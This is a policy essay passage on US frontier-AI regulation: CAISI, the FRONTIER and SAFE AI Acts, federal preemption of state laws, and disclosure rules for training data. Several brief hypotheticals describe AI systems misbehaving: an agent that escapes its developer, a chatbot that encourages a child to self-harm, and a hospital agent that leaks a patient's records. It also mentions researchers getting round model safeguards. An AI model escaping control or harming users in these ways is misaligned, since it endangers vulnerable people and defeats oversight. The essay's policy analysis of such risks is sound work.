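CAISI can test models that developers give it, but it has no statute of its own and can't compel companies to submit their models. A bill to write it into law passed the House Science Committee in June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The text would have renamed it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and given the Commerce Department 60 days to establish it, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

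In the same month as the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. It told Anthropic that the company needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways round their safeguards. Mills calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that the department restricted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Export law can also affect releases inside the United States, since sharing controlled technology with a foreign national there may count as an export.

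Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. If so, the United States already has a kind of licensing, but without published criteria or deadlines for decisions.

On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which oversees federal work in this area (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

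On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the accord. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

| Federal measure | What it asks of developers | Binding on them? |
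|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Submit frontier models for a 30-day review | No |
| CAISI testing | Let the government test their models | No |
| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic | Get a licence before exporting certain models | Yes |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Set up safety teams and hire outside auditors | No |

A company that misses a deadline under the accord breaks a promise to the president, but the accord imposes no penalty. A company that sells to the government or needs its export licences may still have a strong incentive to keep that promise. Without a penalty set in the accord, a company's treatment may also depend on its relations with the administration.

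### Capture by large developers

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Critics of a new AI agency fear this kind of capture. Perhaps five to ten American companies are at the frontier, and the regulator would depend on them for models and technical information, and often for recruits. Officials might hesitate to offend a future employer. Large developers might also welcome rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

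The clearest recent example of a company trying to shape the law predates any regulator. In October Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and would have let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

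The draft only partly fits the capture theory. A company that wanted to keep out small rivals would ask for a demanding regulator, but Anthropic proposed a fairly weak one. Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to require a court's approval, since the government had recently restricted the company without much process. Still, safety advocates were right to notice that the company would have been writing limits on its own regulator.

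Supporters of a new body can reduce the risk by exempting small developers and making the regulator's work public. The July FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large developers. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they check. A similar yearly report on where the regulator's own officials worked before joining and after leaving would cost little and address the problem more directly.

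Refusing to create a regulator doesn't remove the pressure. Six companies now deal directly with a White House task force on voluntary terms. Outsiders have fewer ways to challenge that arrangement than to comment on a proposed rule.

### Political misuse of release decisions

A government that decides which models may be released could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a public dispute over how the military could use the company's AI in classified work, and Anthropic is challenging the decision in court (Axios' *AI+ Government*). Under a licensing law with no firm deadlines, officials wouldn't need such a declaration, because they could delay the decision on a company's next model.

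The bills give the regulator little independence from the president. All three place it in the Commerce Department, and under the July FRONTIER Act the Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary. Hashim and colleagues wrote in November that it would be unwise to rely on the executive branch in its current "capricious" state. Two weeks later they called the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, although it would let a Cabinet member block releases. Both judgements are defensible, but anyone who holds both needs to explain what would stop the Secretary from acting capriciously.

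Officials already have the power to hold back models, and a statute could restrict it. In a commentary on the June draft bill, LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, objected that officials had improvised a heavy-handed response, using powers not designed for frontier AI and giving the affected company no due process. A good statute would define the danger, require written reasons and let the company appeal quickly to a judge.

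These protections work better for emergency orders than for licensing. A judge can check whether there was evidence of an imminent catastrophe, but it is harder to review a refusal to approve a model when nobody agrees on which tests would prove it safe. Licensing therefore leaves more room for political favouritism. This is a good reason to set binding standards and give the regulator an emergency power, rather than require approval for every release, at least until the tests improve.

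### A wider remit and a shortage of staff

Another worry is that an agency created for biological weapons and cyberattacks will later regulate chatbots' opinions or everyday software. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the regulator would struggle to expand its own powers. Congress may be more likely to expand them. Trahan added self-improving AI to the FRONTIER Act within four months, and the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit the resources that developers put into frontier models. Legislators may have good reasons for each addition, but companies couldn't assume that the agency's remit would stay narrow.

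The same court decision makes a very narrow statute risky. If the statute let the regulator act only on dangers listed in 2026, the regulator might have to go back to Congress when a new danger appeared.

Hiring may become a problem sooner. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* describes CAISI as short of money and talent and mentions the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Its author doubts that a new office in the same department would do better. The EU's experience gives that view some support, since its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. A staff shortage would probably affect the SAFE AI Act most, because it requires government evaluators at every covered company.

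Private verifiers could supply some of the missing staff, but some of the science they would need doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's federal blueprint because its evaluations and audits rely on methods that "do not yet exist". *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, similarly argues that more money alone wouldn't let CAISI certify models, because researchers can't say when they have tested a system enough to call it safe.

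A new regulator could do useful work in its first year without a test that proves a model safe. It could receive incident reports, inspect security and check whether companies do what they promise. These tasks would be easier to staff than evaluations of frontier models, which few people can do, because they mainly need lawyers and security engineers.

### Several offices for the same incident

A new regulator might also duplicate the work of other bodies. Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. A rival bill from Ted Lieu and other House members would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records such as model weights (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). The department could also order shutdowns in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under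 new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force has asked an official, Emil Michael, to set up a reporting system too. A Senate proposal would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by some AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026).

If all of these went ahead, a developer whose agent escaped might have to report the same event to several federal offices and to California. Congress could fix much of this by having one office collect and share the reports. It would be a more serious problem if two departments could each shut down a model, because one might order the developer to switch it off while the other wanted it kept running under observation to find out what it had done.

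Duplication is partly an argument for the new regulator, since these overlapping proposals exist because no office is clearly responsible. But the argument holds only if Congress gives the new body the job and takes it away from the others.

### What the bills leave to sector regulators

The three bills mostly don't cover everyday uses of AI. The July FRONTIER Act sets the same thresholds for a catastrophic risk as SB 53, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. A hiring tool that ranks women too low wouldn't meet those thresholds, nor would a medical app that gives one patient a dangerous dose. Such cases would still fall under discrimination law and the FDA. The bills therefore follow the White House's March framework in relying on sector regulators for these uses, but ignore its advice not to create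 a new federal rulemaking body.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could extend further into ordinary uses of AI. If a hospital's AI agent sent a patient's records to a stranger without anyone intending it, the patient might be able to sue the model's developer, even though the hospital chose how to use the agent. That would depend on how the Act's final text defines an unintended action.

An emergency order would affect sector regulators too. Switching off a model would disable the medical app and every other product that runs on it, so the Commerce Department would need to ask the FDA what patients might lose. The new office would be little help, though, with an update that makes every product running on the model slightly less accurate. Such a fault would probably fall far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and a register of developers doesn't record which hospitals and banks use their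 models.

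## Dividing the work between states and the federal government

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier models, so Congress will have to decide what happens to those laws if it creates a federal regulator. A common proposal is for the federal government to regulate how developers build models and for the states to regulate harmful uses.

A developer usually sells one model in all fifty states, so a California rule about training changes the product that people in Ohio use. But when an employer uses a model to reject an applicant, the harm happens in a particular state, whose legislature has long experience with employment law. The distinction between development and use has therefore become a way to divide power between the states and the federal government. This makes the distinction harder to apply, because courts would have to decide whether each state law regulates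 development or use.

### From a moratorium to a minimum standard

An early attempt at preemption did not distinguish between AI applications and AI development. In 2025 Congress considered barring states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

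President Trump then acted without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he complained that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for startups. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws and deny some federal broadband money to states that have them. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to look for ways to override state law through a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission to do so through its ban on deceptive practices.

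The order covers state AI laws generally but singles out only Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which was mainly about uses such as hiring. The order could not cancel any state law by itself. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Agencies can sometimes override state law, but only with authority from Congress, and the statutes that give these two commissions their powers long predate AI models.

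Lawsuits are a more realistic threat, as Colorado found when the Justice Department joined xAI's case. The order suggests arguing that states unconstitutionally regulate commerce beyond their borders. That argument has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California pork rule that mostly affected farms in other states.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws by statute. Its *National Policy Framework Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that states not regulate AI development at all, on the grounds that development is an "inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers, their zoning laws, and control over their own use of AI.

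The White House would also limit state rules on the use of AI. States could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that is lawful without it. An employer may lawfully rank applicants by hand, so a state law on AI hiring tools might fail that test. The White House also advised Congress not to create a federal AI regulator. If Congress followed both recommendations, there would be very little regulation of frontier model development.

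*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." It at least included federal duties in exchange.

In July the two sponsors replaced that clause with a narrower one in the FRONTIER Act, which restricts states by subject instead of by stage in a model's life. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, their rules for deployers and users, and their laws protecting minors. The summary lists SB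 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, although the word "new" could leave room to argue that existing duties survive.

According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the change won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the July bill an improvement that still needed "critical changes".

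Trahan's November revision would not override stronger state laws, according to the comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford. Federal law would then set a minimum standard. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gave them 72 hours, they would have to meet New York's deadline. It would be harder to say which law is stronger if one required a public audit and the other a stricter but confidential one.

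The revision may also lose Republican votes. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that Obernolte spent months trying to find a Democrat who would support preemption, and a federal minimum gives him little of what he wanted.

### Where development ends

The June draft is still the clearest attempt to define the boundary, although the July bill replaced its clause. The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Deploying a model meant making it available for use, copying or combination with other software. States could regulate anything that happened from then on.

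States could clearly still have regulated an employer's use of a hiring tool. But a health company that fine-tuned a model on medical images would have become the developer of the new version, so a state could have regulated the finished app but not the fine-tuning specifically.

The developer's in-house coding agent is harder to classify because the definition doesn't say who must have access to a model before it counts as deployed. If staff access is enough, states could have regulated the agent. If only outside customers count, the agent would have stayed in development for as long as the company kept it in-house, and no state law written for AI development could have applied to it.

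The sponsors' examples show how uncertain the boundary was. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists part of California's SB 942 among the laws that the draft would preempt. That law requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. Those outputs reach people after deployment, so one might have expected the law to survive. Trahan's office also wrote that the draft would "federalize" the three state laws on frontier models, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* notes that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

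The courts would have had to interpret "specifically regulating", a phrase that Bullock could not find in any existing preemption statute. A court might ask whether a state law mentions model development, or whether the law has the effect of regulating it. Bullock expects courts to look at the effect, because of cases such as *National Meat Association v. Harris*. In that case, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses in a way that states could not. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots on the market could be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

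Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted Texas's HB 149 and Colorado's SB 26-189, the narrower laws those states adopted after their first proposals ran into trouble. Both laws mostly regulate uses of AI, but Texas also prohibits developing a system with the intent of producing child sexual abuse material, and Colorado requires developers to document their products. A court might have struck down only these provisions on development and left the employer's duties in place.

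### What New York and Illinois add to California's law

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely resemble SB 53. They use the same compute and revenue thresholds and also require safety frameworks and incident reports. They differ from it in deadlines, penalties and supervision.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
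| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million after a first violation | $3 million after a first violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filings on the developer's ownership and business | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who can write detailed rules | No agency, though one recommends new definitions | Department of Financial Services, within limits | No agency has explicit power |

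The dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and most of the comparison comes from the Future of Privacy Forum. New York has already opened its register of developers, but neither its law nor Illinois's was in force by early December 2026. California is therefore the only state with experience of a frontier-model law in force, and that experience is less than a year old.

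New York made an unusual choice of supervisor, its Department of Financial Services, which mainly oversees banks and insurers. The department knows how to supervise companies, the approach Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, but would need to learn about AI. Illinois imposes the most demanding duty, the audit, but has little means of shaping it. The statute requires competent auditors who follow generally accepted standards, but gives no agency explicit power to define competence or the standards. Because the developer chooses and pays its auditor, Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble.

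### One national rule or several state ones

Supporters of a national rule want to avoid what Representative Scott Peters called a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). So far, there is little evidence that frontier developers face a costly patchwork. Their transparency duties are substantially the same in all three states, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the usual deadline in each. Few companies are large enough to have the main duties.

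Smaller companies have a better complaint, because California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, has no size threshold and so covers startups and open-source developers too. But state laws differ most on uses of AI, where Texas and Colorado have quite different rules for employers. A plan that has the federal government regulate only development would leave most of those differences in place.

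Expertise is a stronger reason for a national rule. The federal government handles national security and has far more experience writing complex technical regulations than the states do. Trahan's office said the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing body, compared with its current $15 million. Bullock cites xAI's safety framework as an example of a problem that a state law cannot easily fix. The company complies with SB 53 by describing its practices in cursory terms, and California has no realistic way to make it say more. The Commerce Department could have set minimum standards under the June draft.

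That advantage depends on the department using its powers. Bullock himself notes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

The best argument for state regulation is the states' record. Three states enacted laws on frontier models in less than a year, while Congress debated bills and passed none. Congress has also learned from the states. Bullock finds that the June draft took some transparency provisions from SB 53 almost word for word. States can also test ideas, so that the rest of the country can avoid any that fail. Illinois is about to try mandatory audits, and Virginia considered licensing private verifiers but has commissioned a study for now.

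Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Bullock worries less about the laws the draft would have displaced than about those it would have stopped states from passing from 2027 to 2029. California's experience supports him. Within SB 53's first year, the state learned that the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and its officials are already recommending changes. Under the June draft, only Congress could have closed that gap.

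A federal minimum that states can exceed also has a drawback. Developers are unlikely to train a separate model for California, so one large state could set a stricter rule for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote there. This is a fair objection to state limits on what developers may build, but a much weaker one to a requirement that they send a report to a state agency.

The states could also share enforcement. Under the July bill, a state attorney general could receive developers' reports, sue for penalties and request a review of excessive redactions, according to text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But a federal lawsuit over the same violation would block new state lawsuits against that company and suspend existing ones, so a weak federal case could delay a strong state case.

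Preemption is easiest to justify when Congress replaces a state duty with a federal one that works at least as well. Bullock would accept this one-for-one exchange, and the July bill came fairly close to it. Even so, Congress would do better to keep the state laws until the federal regulator is running than to remove them on the day the president signs the bill.

### A chatbot that harms a child

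Suppose a state passes a law making developers liable if their chatbots encourage children to harm themselves. A fourteen-year-old talks for weeks to a developer's general chatbot, which encourages self-harm, and the parents sue under the law. The chatbot's tendency to do this came from training, but the harm happened long after release.

Trump's December order includes an exception for child safety, but only in the section on the legislation his advisers were to draft. The exception does not apply to the litigation task force, so the Justice Department could still challenge the state law in court.

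Under the White House's March framework, the answer would depend on how Congress wrote the exception for child protection. The framework would preserve general laws that protect children, and a statute written only for chatbots might not count as one. The framework would also stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, but that shouldn't help the developer here, because its own product caused the harm and no third party broke the law.

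The June draft would have protected an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product, since it left common-law remedies alone. The claim under the new statute would have been less secure. The state would say that it was regulating use, because the chatbot was offered to the public. The developer would reply that only retraining could reliably prevent such conversations, so the law in effect regulated development. Bullock puts existing laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, in this uncertain category.

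The state would be in a stronger position if the company could comply by checking users' ages, filtering the chatbot's answers or ending dangerous conversations, because none of these requires changing the model. Its position would be weaker if another firm had built the chatbot and the parents sued the company that supplied the model. The supplier might have done little more than train the model and sell access to it, so a law aimed at the supplier would look much more like a rule on development.

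The July bill would avoid this argument because it preserves state laws that protect minors and displaces only state duties that concern catastrophic risks. The parents' case could go ahead without a judge first deciding whether the chatbot's fault came from its development or its use.

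## Whether developers should disclose their pre-training data

A court deciding whether a chatbot's fault came from its training would want to know what data the chatbot was trained on, but most developers publish little about this. The EU and California now require public summaries of training data. Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to block the California law, and researchers who have graded the European summaries find most of them too vague to use.

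A developer could disclose the sources, size, collection dates and licences of its pre-training data. It could also disclose whether the data includes personal information, what the developer filtered out, and how much of the data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate the model. It could publish this information or share it only with a regulator, researchers who agree to keep it secret, or the owners of particular works.

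### Who needs to know what

Many test questions are on the internet, so a model may have seen them, with the answers, during pre-training. If it has, its score partly measures memory, which researchers call contamination. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues commissioned about 1,200 new problems that matched a popular public test in style and difficulty, then gave both sets to the same models. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger in models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions. The leading models of the time showed little sign of contamination, so it doesn't explain every high score.

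A developer can check for leaked test questions more directly by searching its training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test, though this would miss reworded questions. It could then publish the share of questions that leaked and the model's score on the rest, without naming any of its data sources. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it assessed adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with test data, although 12 of them publish results from tests of their models' abilities.

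The missing figure matters to the health company with the medical app. Under the FDA discussion paper's approach, device makers would begin with benchmark tests, and a model that had memorised the benchmark could pass without being safer for patients. Leaked questions do less harm in tests for dangerous abilities, because there they make a model look more dangerous than it is.

Training data also affects what an attacker can learn from a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, filtering out text about biological threats from the pre-training data for some of them. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological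 threats.

A regulator worried about open-weight models would therefore want to know what the developer filtered and how well the filter worked. It would also need to ask about search tools, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied in the prompt. Publishing a detailed account of the filter might help an attacker work out what to add back, so the developer should give that account to the regulator privately.

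Disclosure is less useful for tracing bias. If a developer reveals that most of its training text is American, the software firm with the hiring tool knows to test the tool more carefully on applications from other countries. But a list of sources won't show why the tool ranks women low, and the firm would learn more by testing it.

Copyright owners need the most detail. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok was trained on her drawings can use the summary required by California law to find a likely source and collection period, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, according to the Popular AI newsletter article *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Even a lawsuit may not produce a full answer. In one copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, among its training data. The judge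 called that "rather fanciful", Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports.

| Purpose | What the developer would have to disclose | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging test scores | Overlap between the training data and the test | Anyone who relies on the score |
| Tracing dangerous knowledge | What the developer filtered out, and how well | Regulators and evaluators |
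| Enforcing copyright | Websites and datasets, or individual works | Rights holders |
| Enforcing privacy law | Personal data, including data from the developer's own users | Data protection authorities and the people concerned |
| Choosing a model for a product | Languages, regions and the date the data ends | Deployers and the firms that supply them |

The last row needs the least detail. For example, a health company mainly needs to know that the data ends before regulators issued a new warning about a drug.

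### The European template and California's twelve topics

The AI Act requires every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including developers of open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's format. The summary covers every stage of training, but not the documents that a finished model retrieves while answering a question.

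The developer ticks one of three boxes for the amount of each kind of data. The boxes for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so one model in the middle range could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example ticks "more than 10 trillion", the formula for training compute gives at least 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. An outsider could tell that the model exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but not whether it reaches California's threshold of 10²⁶.

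The template requires more detail about websites. Developers must name their crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers must also name each public dataset they used that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets for that kind of data.

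For licensed data, a developer need only state whether it has licences from rights holders and for what kinds of content, because those rights holders already know about the deal. The Commission also recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain not on the list, but developers can refuse. The AI Office checks that the summary is adequate but does not investigate whether a developer used a particular book.

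California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems available to the public in the state, including free ones. According to Popular AI, developers have to publish a summary that addresses 12 topics, such as the sources or owners of their datasets, the purpose the data serves, and whether they used synthetic data. A company that substantially modifies someone else's system also has to publish a summary.

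| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | January 2026, for releases since January 2022 |
| Amount of data | Three broad bands | Number of data points, which may be a range |
| Scraped websites | Top 10% of domains | No list expressly required |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences, and for what kinds of content | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
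| Personal data | Which of the developer's products supplied user data | Whether the datasets contain personal information |
| Filtering | Steps to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data |
| Overlap with tests | Not required | Not required |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | None of its own, though the state may use its unfair competition law |

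Neither law requires the overlap figure, which would be among the cheapest items to publish and the least useful to a rival.

Developers were slow to use the European template. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began. Open Future, a group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, wrote in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI's description of the model's data did "not remotely resemble" what the template requires. It found the same of Google and Mistral. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively for summaries and had found five to assess by 12 January 2026.

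Publication picked up before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, AIAL, an Irish research group that publishes these assessments, counted 39 summaries and 20 models that should have had one but didn't. It graded 38 of the summaries, mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness, and accused most developers of box-ticking. The grades reflect the group's reading of the Act. Some summaries may comply with the law and still deserve a D, because the template leaves out much of what a rights holder would want.

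The form does reveal some differences between developers. xAI's first European summary, for Grok 4.5, reports all six types of source in the template and the largest size band for text, images, audio and video. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* finds that the questions about sources distinguish developers meaningfully, but that the size bands often group very different models together.

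The Californian summaries that Popular AI describes are less detailed. OpenAI lists only broad categories of data for its various systems, such as public material, partner data, user data and synthetic data, and says it began collecting around 2018. xAI also lists only broad categories.

### xAI's challenge to the Californian law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint that the law is a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, that revealing its secrets would amount to taking its property, and that the law is too vague to follow.

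The free-speech dispute depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. California regards the summaries as facts about a product, which a state can more easily require companies to disclose. The Supreme Court's *Zauderer* doctrine supports such requirements, but xAI wants to limit it to preventing deception in advertising or, failing that, to speech that proposes a sale.

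LawAI warns that this reading would also call into question SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and common disclosure rules in other industries. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the appeal court's reasoning could do similar damage even if xAI loses.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. He applied an intermediate standard, stricter than California wanted but easier to meet than the one xAI wanted, and found that the company had not shown it was likely to win. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

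xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should have temporary relief, so the constitutional questions may stay open for some time after the ruling.

Outside groups support the state. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the law helps users make informed decisions and doesn't seem to burden xAI's speech unduly. A group of AI researchers and advocates told the court that undisclosed data can hide personal information, contaminated benchmarks and illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

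California defends AB 2013 partly as a way for people to judge a system's biases, but LawAI points out that the law requires no information about bias. The state also tells the court that a high-level description is enough. If summaries as general as OpenAI's comply, the law puts few trade secrets at risk but also gives the public very little information. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information ends, and the law's twelve open-ended topics don't set an obvious limit.

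### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best evidence on what companies voluntarily disclose is the index that Wan and colleagues published in December 2025, the third edition since 2023. It scores each company on 100 questions about its leading model, from the sources of its data to its effects after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results.

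The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Companies scored 31% on disclosing how they acquired their data. They scored 15% on disclosing its properties, such as size and languages, which was the lowest score for any topic. Eight of the thirteen companies scored zero on data properties. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

The 17-point fall exaggerates the change, because the researchers had made the index harder. Only nine of the 100 questions were the same as in 2024, and 55 were new. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

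The companies and researchers chose models that were current in May 2025, before either law applied, so the low average does not show that disclosure laws fail. This edition is more useful as a baseline for the next one.

IBM scored 95 overall, with full marks for data, so a company can answer these questions and stay in business. But doing so might cost a frontier developer more. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value the assurance, and it put the cost of its small Granite model at about $10 million. A company that has spent far more on its data has more to lose if a rival copies its methods.

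### Trade secrets, lawsuits and unanswerable questions

The trade-secret objection concerns that recipe. xAI's complaint describes datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", and the company later argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming material it obtained from other people as its own secret. But a recipe can be secret even if all its ingredients are public. The better reply is that a law need not require developers to disclose the recipe. The EU template does not require the exact mix of sources, and xAI has completed it for Grok 4.5.

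Disclosure can also invite lawsuits. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and Wan and colleagues think that continuing litigation discourages companies from describing their data. Authors get evidence when a developer names a pirated library but almost none when it writes "publicly available data", so voluntary disclosure exposes the more candid developers to greater legal risk.

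A mandatory rule reduces this problem only if it is specific, because a vague rule lets cautious companies keep disclosing little. If a developer broke the law, its legal exposure is a reason to require disclosure. Legal exposure is a stronger objection where courts haven't yet decided whether a type of training is lawful, since a developer could face years of legal costs for something that turns out to be permitted.

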